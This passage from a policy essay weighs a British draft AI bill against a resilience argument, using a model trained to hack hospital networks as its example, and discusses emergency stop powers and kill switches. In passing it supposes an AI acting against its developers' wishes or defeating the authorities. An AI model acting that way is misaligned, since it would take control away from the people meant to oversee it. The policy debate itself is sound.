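The British draft and the case for resilience conflict over hacking skills. Suppose a company trains a model to break into hospital networks on its own so that hospitals can find and repair their weaknesses. According to the view behind the draft, this training brings the model closer to one that could defeat the authorities, and the company's good intentions would be no defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that criminals will have similar models within months, and a ban would leave the hospitals without the best way to prepare.

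Both sides have a point, because the same skill creates two dangers. If the main danger is criminals using the model, hospitals gain from having it first. If the main danger is the model acting against its developers' wishes, giving hospitals early access doesn't help, because the hazard begins during training. Restricting a finished model to selected defenders for a few months would suit people who worry mostly about criminals, but not anyone who thinks the company should never have trained it.

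Emergency powers cause a similar conflict. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and renew the order after explaining why to Parliament. One MP proposed a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in PoliticsHome. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, although they accept that a real emergency might call for them. They point to the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Whether a power to stop any model quickly would do more good than harm depends on whether the greatest danger is an AI system that nobody controls or a government that controls all of them. Limits such as a short expiry date and court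 review would reduce the risk of government abuse, but officials could still do considerable damage in six months.
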